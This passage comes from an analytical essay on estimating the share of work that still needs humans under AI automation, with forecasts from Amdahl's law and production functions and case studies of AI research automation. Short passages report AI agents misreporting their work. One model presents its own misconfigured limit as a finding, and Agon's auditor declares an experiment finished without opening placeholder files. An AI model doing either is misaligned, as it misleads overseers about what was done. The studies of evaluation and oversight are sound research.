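Each project is scored all or nothing, so a video that needs one caption corrected fails just like an empty file. The 58.7% left over from the 41.3% score is therefore the share of projects that failed, not the share of work that people must do. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete, 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some in more than one category. A person might fix a corrupted file in minutes by exporting it again, but nearly all the work would remain if an agent delivered eight seconds of animation instead of eight minutes.

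How much h falls depends on how long these repairs take, which the index doesn't measure. The table shows three possibilities. It includes the 11.4 minutes that evaluators took on average to judge a deliverable, because somebody has to find out which projects failed. It also assumes that failed projects were as long as successful ones, which seems reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer.

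| Time to repair a failed project, compared with doing it by hand | h with 2.5% accepted | Ceiling | h with 41.3% accepted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Half | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| A tenth | 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.07 | 15 |

The speedup depends more on repair time than on the headline score. Even the agents of 2025 would have allowed a large speedup if repairs took a tenth of the original time. But the agents of late 2026 would not quite double the speed if every failure meant starting again.

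Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI applies to employees, but the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. The paper warns that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Changing the limit takes seconds, but someone has to notice the problem, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. The newest models have not changed the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

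The Remote Labor Index can also make h look too low for remote work as a whole. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Its briefs are unusually complete, because each came from a professional who had already finished the job and knew what information it required. A real client might have to answer questions halfway through, and that time counts towards h.

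#### Replacing the human judges

Evaluation is a human step too, and the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's overall acceptance rate for earlier models, which was 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive, AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program, which AI agents do less reliably than people. An organisation that used such a judge to decide which work could skip human review would have accepted two to three times as many projects as its clients would have.

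### When human review makes results worse

In many workflows, a person reviews the system's answer and can change it, but this review doesn't always help.

Suppose a system gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of its errors will fix 32. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 960 correct answers, that adds about 10 errors, so review reduces the total from 40 to about 18. If a better system gets only 5 claims wrong, the same reviewer fixes 4 but still adds about 10, so review increases the total from 5 to about 11.

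In general, review improves accuracy only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the fraction of errors the reviewer catches and f is the fraction of correct answers the reviewer spoils. With c at 80% and f at 1%, review helps only if the system is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. This is another reason to defer uncertain cases instead of reviewing everything. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 22 of its 100 least confident claims, so review there would help a lot, but it would probably do harm among the 400 claims where the system made no errors.

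*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, and their results varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular workflow.

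A trial with GPT-4 found a similar loss. The model alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors who could use it scored 76%. Doctors without it scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance.

Reviewers can go wrong by trusting the system too little or too much. In another study that Margondai and colleagues cite, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and were on average no more accurate with them than without them. In an experiment with mammograms, radiologists who were normally right about 80% of the time were right only 20% to 45% of the time when a supposed AI gave them a wrong answer. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but they were still affected.

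Margondai and colleagues argue that much of this reflects badly designed review. They recommend showing reviewers the system's actual error record and giving people the tasks they do better than the AI. These recommendations don't come from a trial of redesigned review, but MASAI offers some support. Radiologists in its AI group examined the images before turning on the AI's marks, and they found more cancers than the control group even though most examinations had one reader instead of two. The trial didn't compare different ways of presenting the marks, so we can't tell how much looking at the images first helped.

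A trial that removes a badly designed review can be misleading. Removing Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would probably have changed almost nothing, but that wouldn't show that a doctor who read the records would find no mistakes. Margondai and colleagues suggest checking the review by hiding known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If an insurer planted 50 wrong decisions and its reviewers caught 10, it would know that they miss about 80% of such errors. It could then improve the review and test it again before deciding whether the work needs a reviewer.

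## How errors in the share change the forecast speedup

Even a well-run trial measures the share, h, with some error. Forecasting the speedup means dividing by h, so when h is small, a small error in h produces a large error in the forecast.

### Why small shares are the hardest to forecast from

The speedup ceiling, 1/h, has a slope of −1/h², so the same error in h changes the ceiling more when h is small. At h = 0.5 the slope is −4, and adding 0.01 to h lowers the ceiling from 2 to about 1.96. At h = 0.1 the slope is −100, and adding 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 10 to about 9.1. At h = 0.02, adding 0.01 lowers it from 50 to about 33.

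The table shows the effect of an error of up to 0.05 in either direction.

| Estimated h | Ceiling if the estimate is right | Range of ceilings | Range of speedups if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4.0 to 6.7 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 to 20 | 4.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges in the last column are narrower because software that is only ten times faster still takes time. In the bottom row, the automated part takes about 9% of the original time, so even a very small h can't reduce the total much. Someone buying today's tools can therefore use a rougher estimate of h than someone forecasting what much faster software could do.

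These are absolute errors, such as failing to count five minutes of checking on a 100-minute claim. If the count so far is 50 minutes of human time, adding the missing five lowers the ceiling only from 2 to about 1.8, but if it is five minutes, the ceiling falls from 20 to 10. Proportional errors change the ceiling by the same factor at any h. For example, if GPT-5 overestimates the unaided time threefold, the ceiling is three times too high whether h is 0.5 or 0.05.

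### Averaging over uncertainty

Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Its average is 0.10, which gives a ceiling of 10, but the average of the two possible ceilings is (20 + 6.7)/2 = 13.3. The lower value of h adds 10 to the ceiling and the higher one takes away only 3.3, so uncertainty about h raises the expected ceiling.

The effect can be much larger when h could be close to zero. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a fraction with a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, set its average at a/(a + b). Beta(2, 18) has an average of 0.10 and puts 90% of the probability between about 0.02 and 0.23. The expected value of 1/h is

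(a + b − 1)/(a − 1) = 19/1 = 19

A forecaster with this belief could correctly calculate a ceiling of 10 or of 19. But 19 is a poor guide to what will probably happen, because the ceiling has only a 26% chance of being that high. About a sixth of the 19 comes from values of h below 0.01, which together have a 1.5% probability.

The median ceiling is 11.5, so the true ceiling is as likely to be above 11.5 as below it. The median is the better summary for a single workflow, especially when we can't rule out values of h near zero. Beta(1, 9) also has a mean of 0.10 but puts a little more weight near zero. Its median ceiling is 13.5, while its expected ceiling is infinite. Hardly anyone has enough evidence to choose between these two distributions, so a forecast shouldn't depend on the choice.

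A manager planning staff for many workflows of equal size should average h instead, because the remaining hours are proportional to h. If h averages 0.10, people will still do a tenth of the old work, and the ceiling for the whole group is 10. The expected ceiling of 19 is the right figure only for someone whose benefit is proportional to the speedup. With k = 10 the choice barely matters, since the expected speedup is 5.7 and the speedup at the average h is 5.3.

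### Random error, shared bias and drift

A larger sample makes an estimate of h more precise, but it cures only one of three kinds of error. If individual measurements of h have a standard deviation s, the typical error of an average of n independent measurements is

√(s²/n + b² + d²)

Here b is a bias that affects every measurement, and d is how far h has moved since the study.

Suppose an insurer times people on a sample of claims, and the human share, h, varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 25 claims, the random error in the average is 0.05. With 2,500 claims, it falls to 0.005, so an estimate of 0.10 seems to put the speedup ceiling between 9.5 and 10.5. But if the observers miss five minutes of review that people do in another program, the true h is 0.15 and the ceiling is 6.7. The larger sample narrows the range around the estimate without correcting for the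 missed review.

As with exposure ratings, averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the measurements share, so the insurer needs a second method that misses different things. Following a few dozen claims through every program would be more useful than timing another 2,500 the same way.

Drift is a change in h itself. If better software cut h by a quarter each year, h would fall from 0.10 to 0.075 after one year and 0.056 after two, and the speedup ceiling would rise from 10 to 13 and then 18. A larger sample can make the problem worse if it takes longer to collect, because the early cases then come from software no longer in use. Small studies repeated every few months would track h better than one large study.

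### When the mix of work can change

Even with a perfect estimate of h, a forecast requires an assumption about how the work fits together. Amdahl's law assumes that each finished job always takes the same automated and human work, but people may do more of whatever has become faster. A design team that can make prototypes in minutes might build and test twenty, and so spend less time deliberating over each one.

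Economists describe such possibilities with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Let M be the amount of automated work and P the amount of human work, both set to 1 before automation. A Cobb-Douglas function multiplies them:

Y = M^(1 − h) × P^h

A 1% increase in M raises output by about (1 − h)%, no matter how much automated work there already is. METR's rule that value equals the square root of the product of coding and meetings is a Cobb-Douglas function with h = 0.5.

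A constant-elasticity function adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Anthropic varied in its national estimate:

Y = [(1 − h)M^r + hP^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 0, output becomes the smaller of M and P, which is the fixed-recipe case. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, even unlimited automated work can't replace the human part.

If software makes the automated part k times faster, and people divide their time to produce the most, output from the same total time rises by a factor of

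G = [h + (1 − h)k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives exactly Amdahl's formula, so the forecasts are easy to compare.

| Assumption | Gain at h = 0.2, k = 10 | Largest gain at h = 0.2 | Largest gain at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl (σ = 0) | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Constant elasticity, σ = 0.25 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 22 |
| Constant elasticity, σ = 0.5 | 4.9 | 25 | 100 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 6.3 | No limit | No limit |

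With the same h and the same software, the forecast gain ranges from 3.6 to 6.3 depending on σ. Amdahl's formula gives 6.3 only if h is 0.065 instead of 0.2, so a wrong assumption about σ can matter as much as a large error in h. The two errors also compound, because halving h doubles the largest possible gain under Amdahl's law but quadruples it when σ is 0.5.

The right value of σ depends on the work. For the insurance claim, σ is close to zero because extra drafts can't replace the decision to pay. The higher gains also reflect a change in the mix of output, as METR's uplift on new tasks does.

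### From code written to software released

Software development is a rare case where we can compare these assumptions with data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and unattended agents. They compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier.

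The gains shrank at each stage towards a finished product. With the effects of all three generations combined, developers changed 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes). They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, such as review, in the later stages.

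Suppose we take commits as the measure of coding and releases as the measure of output, so that coding rose by a factor of A = 2.8 and output by a factor of 1.3. If people's effort on everything else stayed the same, a constant-elasticity function gives an output gain of

[θA^r + 1 − θ]^(1/r)

where θ (the Greek letter theta) is the weight on coding. The Cobb-Douglas version is A^θ. For Amdahl's formula, we can treat 2.8 as the speedup on coding and solve for h. Each version can fit both numbers exactly, but they disagree about what would happen if coding rose eightfold, as Anthropic has reported for its own code.

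| Assumption | Weight on coding | Weight on everything else | Releases if coding rises 8-fold | Releases with unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, σ = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.32 times | 1.33 times |
| Amdahl's formula | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.46 times | 1.56 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.70 times | No limit |

If σ is 0.25, developers have already had nearly all the gain that faster coding can bring, but under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) they can keep gaining. The two headline figures alone are consistent with either forecast, because a single pair of numbers isn't enough to determine both θ and σ.

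The Amdahl row applies Amdahl's law loosely. If every release took fixed amounts of coding and human effort, coding and releases would have risen by the same factor, unless developers wrote code that was never released. The formula still fits because it is algebraically identical to a constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.5 and human effort held constant.

Demirer and colleagues overcame the shortage of data by using all six stages. They fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, so any later gain must have passed through the other stages. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 at every stage. Applying their formula five times to the 228% rise in lines of code gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% they observed.

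In this fitted model, even unlimited code would raise releases by 9.4%. Yet developers who adopted agents that work alongside them published 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' help at later stages, such as preparing pull requests. That is plausible, but a higher elasticity would also produce a larger gain. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified the real production function.

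The data have other weaknesses as evidence about h. Given the standard errors on releases, the combined gain could be anywhere from about 21% to 40% if the two estimates behind it are independent, which by Amdahl's formula puts h between 0.56 and 0.73. The 180% rise in commits also includes the agents that work unattended, while the 30% rise in releases includes no contribution from them, because they can't publish a release themselves. Leaving them out of both figures lowers the estimate of h from 0.64 to 0.61. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run, though Docker may have caused some of that.

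The choice of output matters more than any of these. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. If output means software that people use, the gain so far is close to zero. That could be because the extra apps are worse, or because users' attention is limited and new apps take time to find an audience. In the second case, the bottleneck isn't human work, so it wouldn't show up in a study of developers' hours.

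### Waiting for a reviewer

Production functions describe how much work gets done but not how long each piece waits. Where software hands work to a person, an error in the estimated human minutes per case can affect delay much more than output.

Mathews's figures for the queue at a single reviewer match a simple model in which cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average. If the average review takes m minutes and the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average time from arrival to completion is

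m/(1 − u)

If each review takes 6 minutes and eight cases arrive an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and the average case takes 6/0.2 = 30 minutes, including waiting. If faster software raises the rate by an eighth, to nine cases an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average doubles to 6/0.1 = 60 minutes.

Now suppose the office sends eight cases an hour, but a review takes 6.6 minutes, 10% longer than estimated. The load is 88% instead of 80%, and the average case takes 55 minutes instead of 30, although the reviewer's maximum falls only from 10 cases an hour to 9.1. At 7.5 minutes a review, the reviewer would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

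Waits are shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average case would take 18 minutes at 80% load and 33 at 90%. That time still nearly doubles, so a forecast of turnaround time must include the reviewer's load as well as h.

### Economy-wide forecasts from a small affected share

Economists use the same kind of arithmetic to forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, but with shares of total cost instead of shares of a working day. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem, as Anthropic later did, and multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) repeats the calculation with other published inputs.

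| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Aghion and Bunel, highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Exposed work worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| **Work affected** | **4.6%** | **30%** | **54%** |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **Extra productivity growth, points a year** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **1.24** |

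The highest forecast is nearly 18 times the lowest. The share of work affected accounts for a factor of 12, and the saving on each task accounts for a factor of only 1.5.

With 95.4% of work unaffected, the curve 1/h is almost straight, so small errors in h barely change the forecast. Even if AI did the other 4.6% instantly, Amdahl's formula would give a gain of just 4.8%. The forecasts differ because the estimates of the affected share are far apart, and much of that gap comes from drift. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from ratings of what language models could do in early 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel get 50% by assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year, and 80% by assuming that they halve every year.

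Neither calculation includes faster research. Acemoglu says he left it out because large-scale advances of this kind seem unlikely within ten years (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*). Other forecasters using similar methods have reached much higher figures. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which the projected effect on labour productivity ranges from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

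### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes. For large ones, the elasticity of substitution matters again, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set it at 0.3. Tasks in their model are weak links, meaning that every task is essential and the scarcest ones hold back the whole economy. If AI made tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by a factor of

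(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP. Under this formula, doing all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 19%, though their paper gives 18%. The gain depends heavily on σ and would be 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75.

The calculation also depends on the condition that "nothing else changed," so the people who used to do cognitive work are left idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it equally well, that work would have twice as many people, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Amdahl's law assumes this kind of move, with people spending the time they save on the work that still needs them.

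Two kinds of evidence support a low σ. A review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than that. The share of US business income going to computers also fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if more computing can't easily make up for a shortage of other things. The estimate of 0.25 from software development is weaker evidence, because it describes the stages of one industry and rests on autocomplete alone.

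Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, including in research, so that new ideas speed up the automation that produces more ideas. To calibrate this, they asked ChatGPT how much work machines had taken over in the past. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, or about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and tested how much their results depend on it. With their original figures, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that lower limit falls to 0.1 points.

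An error like this could have an even larger effect on growth in the distant future. When the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the model's long-run growth rate in income per person is

Φn/(1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly automation reinforces itself. The calibration to private business gives Φ = 0.95 and long-run growth of 19% a year. Under the paper's approximate formula for Φ, with the other inputs unchanged, halving the rate of automation lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. Raising the rate from 1.7% to 2% pushes Φ above 1, and growth then accelerates without limit. The forecast is this sensitive because it divides by a small number, as happens when h is near zero or a reviewer is near full load.

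The forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive to the share, because the economy approaches its long-run growth rate very slowly. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. Growth looks the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks stay human forever or none do. After that, it falls towards 0.5% a year if 3% stay human and explodes if none do.

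A second calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are still changing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor's July 2026 critique, cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario.

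Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to how seriously each takes weak links. But someone can accept a low σ and still expect rapid growth if they think AI will soon take over the tasks that are now weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate once the vast majority of these tasks were automated, but expects this to take a long time. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. They disagree about how fast the human-required share will fall, which past data on σ can't settle.

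## Measuring the human part of AI research

How fast the human-required share falls across the economy may depend on how fast it falls in AI research, because better AI can take over more work in every field, including AI research itself. Measuring h for AI research starts with a list of what researchers do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a team wonders whether a new way of filtering training data would improve its model. Someone has to decide that the idea is worth testing, write the filter, train two models that differ only in their data, watch both runs for faults, and judge whether a small improvement is real. An agent might write the filter in minutes, but deciding whether the improvement justifies repeating the experiment at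 a hundred times the cost is a different kind of work. A job description that doesn't separate the two tasks is no help in estimating h.

### A task list for AI research

The standard job descriptions behind most exposure ratings lump different kinds of work together. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) looks at the occupation in the US database closest to AI R&D, computer and information research scientists, which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

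Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list in June 2026, based on published work and brainstorming. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers monitoring experiments, keeping large computer clusters working and deployed models reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also split tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

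Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, such as with looking things up | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
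| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. Like the levels of the Human Agency Scale, they don't convert into hours. Even the share of tasks rated 5 could mislead. If AI did 54 of 60 tasks alone but the other six took up half of researchers' time, h would be about 0.5, not 0.1.

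A list of what people do now can also include work that nobody will need. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not have to write each other memos, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. If so, timing how long researchers spend on memos would repeat the mistake of timing Ford's clerks as they matched invoices.

### Time logs and decision surveys

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Researcher time allocation is the closest to a time-and-motion study. Software would monitor a researcher's screen, and an AI system would classify the activity as, for example, writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI assistant or reviewing its output. A company would then report the average and median share of time spent on each activity and track both over the months.

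Screen-watching software would miss work done away from the computer, such as solving a problem on a walk. It also wouldn't record effort, and an hour checking an agent's analysis may be more tiring than an hour writing one. The shares could change because the company changed its priorities rather than its tools. Researchers may also object to the monitoring.

The bigger problem for estimating h is that the shares always add up to 100%. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours designing and analysing experiments. With an agent, the same amount of code takes 6 hours of directing and reviewing, and the researcher spends the 14 hours saved on more experiments. Design and analysis now fill 85% of the week. If that 85% were treated as the part AI can't do, the speedup ceiling would be 1.2. But the old week's work now takes 6 + 20 = 26 hours, so h is at most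 0.65 and the ceiling is at least 1.5. A company can use a time log to estimate h only if it also records what the hours produced.

Another metric covers AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would fill in a short survey for each decision, perhaps as part of the sign-off. They would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe any human oversight.

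The answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Companies would also have to agree on which decisions count, and would probably keep the results private. Even an honest answer wouldn't show whether people checked a recommendation before adopting it. Pull requests approved without comment have the same problem.

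For a third metric, companies would sample AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs, and compare how often they turned out to have defects with and without human review. This resembles a trial that withdraws review, except that people would presumably choose to review the riskiest work. Review might therefore be catching many defects even if reviewed and unreviewed code turned out to have defects equally often. Assigning review at random would fix this for code, but a flaw in a research result may not be discovered until long after publication.

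### The Atria Dawn records

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied their own work as they built an AI model of that name, starting from a model made by Z.ai. Their contact addresses are at Fudan University in Shanghai. They collected 769 task records from 56 participants, along with logs from AI agents. Participants reported using AI in 96.5% of the tasks for which they gave a clear answer about its use.

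For 22 of the participants, the researchers calculated how many actions agents took per prompt typed by a person over the previous seven days. The median rose from 11.0 on August 7, 2026, to 28.5 on September 4. That is 61% fewer prompts per agent action, but h may not have fallen at all.

The ratio counts prompts instead of minutes. If a researcher went from 100 two-minute prompts a week to 40 five-minute ones, the human time would stay at 200 minutes. The ratio also rises when an agent splits the same job into smaller steps or retries something that keeps failing. It leaves out the time the work took by hand, which h compares with human time. *Atria Dawn* warns against interpreting the rise as growing autonomy, because people were still making the decisions and each decision set off more agent actions.

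Participants estimated how long 455 completed tasks would have taken them without AI. They put 27% at more than eight hours, and said that another 33% would have been infeasible with the same scope, quality and resources. The infeasible tasks have no time without AI to use as the denominator of h. Counting them as very long tasks would push the average h towards zero and make the ceiling look very high. Estimating h for the other 304 would also require the human time spent with AI, which *Atria Dawn* doesn't report.

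The records are more informative about who decided what. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals, 85.5% about methods and 81.9% about acceptance criteria. In 55.4% of method decisions, a person selected a proposal made by AI. These figures fit Liang's idea that specification stays with people longest, but they don't show that people needed to make these choices. If a researcher nearly always took the agent's first suggestion, the agent could have gone ahead without asking. Letting agents make a random half of the method decisions and comparing the results would show how much the person's choice added.

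The researchers also asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. In the 588 tasks for which they gave an answer, a person got the work moving again 76% of the time and the agent recovered alone 23% of the time. People mostly added context or clarified the request (35.2%), or diagnosed the fault or changed the method (34.7%), and hardly ever took over the work (0.7%). The 76% probably overstates how often agents need help, because the question covered only the worst difficulty in each task and left out smaller ones that agents fixed alone.

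Later tasks needed similar diagnoses because the researcher remembered the lesson but the agents kept it only in that session or its records. This human time would therefore shrink if the agents retained what they learned across sessions, as it does in Liang's model when the system learns.

### Agon and the claim that some judgment is irreducible

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that some failures in automated research need a human scientist to fix them. Agon runs research projects with teams of AI agents. In its experiments, a "scientist" agent plans, a "coder" carries out the plan and an "auditor" checks the work. After using it in more than ten fields, Sun and colleagues listed 22 kinds of failure under the heading "Where Human Judgment Is Irreducible". They also gave the least intervention that would fix each one, but not all of these interventions support the heading's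 claim.

| Least intervention needed | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt, or agents checking each other | 6 | Waiting five hours to discover that a job crashed after five seconds |
| A fixed instruction that a person can paste in | 4 | Comparing models tested under different conditions |
| A new instruction from a person each time | 7 | Searching for papers but not reading them |
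| A person watching continuously | 5 | Not noticing that a robot never touched its target |

Ten of the 22 failures need at most an instruction that someone writes once. Sun and colleagues choose not to add such instructions permanently because they want to keep Agon's prompts short, so people spend time pasting them in. The classification is also inconsistent. Their inventory lists giving up after one negative result as visible and fixable by agents checking each other, but a summary matrix lists it as invisible and not fixable by Agon.

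The other 12 are harder to dismiss, but one episode suggests that AI checks could catch at least some of the failures that people had to catch. Agon declared a robotics experiment finished and began writing the paper, although more than thirty results files contained only placeholders. The auditor had counted the files without opening them, and a person found the problem the next morning. The team then gave a single AI model the same files and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. It opened the files and immediately found that the experiment had not met its targets. This account comes from an appendix that Agon generated, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. If the account is accurate, a better division of labour between agents would have been enough to catch the failure without a person.

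The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that people are always the better check. Sun and colleagues say a person could see at once from videos of a robot simulation that the robot was failing, while the agent treated the videos as normal. But according to the appendix, in what appears to be the same episode, the researchers spent a day believing the experiment had collapsed when the robot's actions were correct and the video software had produced corrupted frames.

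People did make a difference in other episodes. They noticed that one method's success rate was implausibly high, and read the code until they found that the method was silently falling back on the strongest model. They also repeatedly ordered the system to try reinforcement learning, and that technique produced the results in the final paper. The system might never have tried it otherwise, but nobody reran the project without those orders to check.

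Sun and colleagues call their claim falsifiable. They accept that a person would not be strictly necessary if more agents, better prompts or automatic checks of file contents could eliminate the failures, but say that none of these alternatives was in place when the failures happened. Since h is the least human time the work needs with a stated technology, their list shows where people helped this system in the first half of 2026 but can't establish how much of that help the work required. They also don't report how many hours people spent. The robotics project had at least eight interventions that changed its direction in 146 rounds of work, but enforcing just one of them took days.

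### Testing research judgment

Choosing which ideas to pursue is the part of research that people most often say only humans can do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

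The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match it 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

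The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests apparently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

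Part of the gap may come from how the test poses the question. Opus wrote each proposal in answer to a prompt, such as a question about why a safety test misses new attacks. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score of 60% implies that it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt, where random guessing would score about 50%. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured whichever proposal answered the prompt better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the prompt raised scores on these pairs by 17 points.

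#### What low agreement means

Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were less than a fifth of the comparisons.

A simple model shows what these numbers could mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

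a² + (1 − a)²

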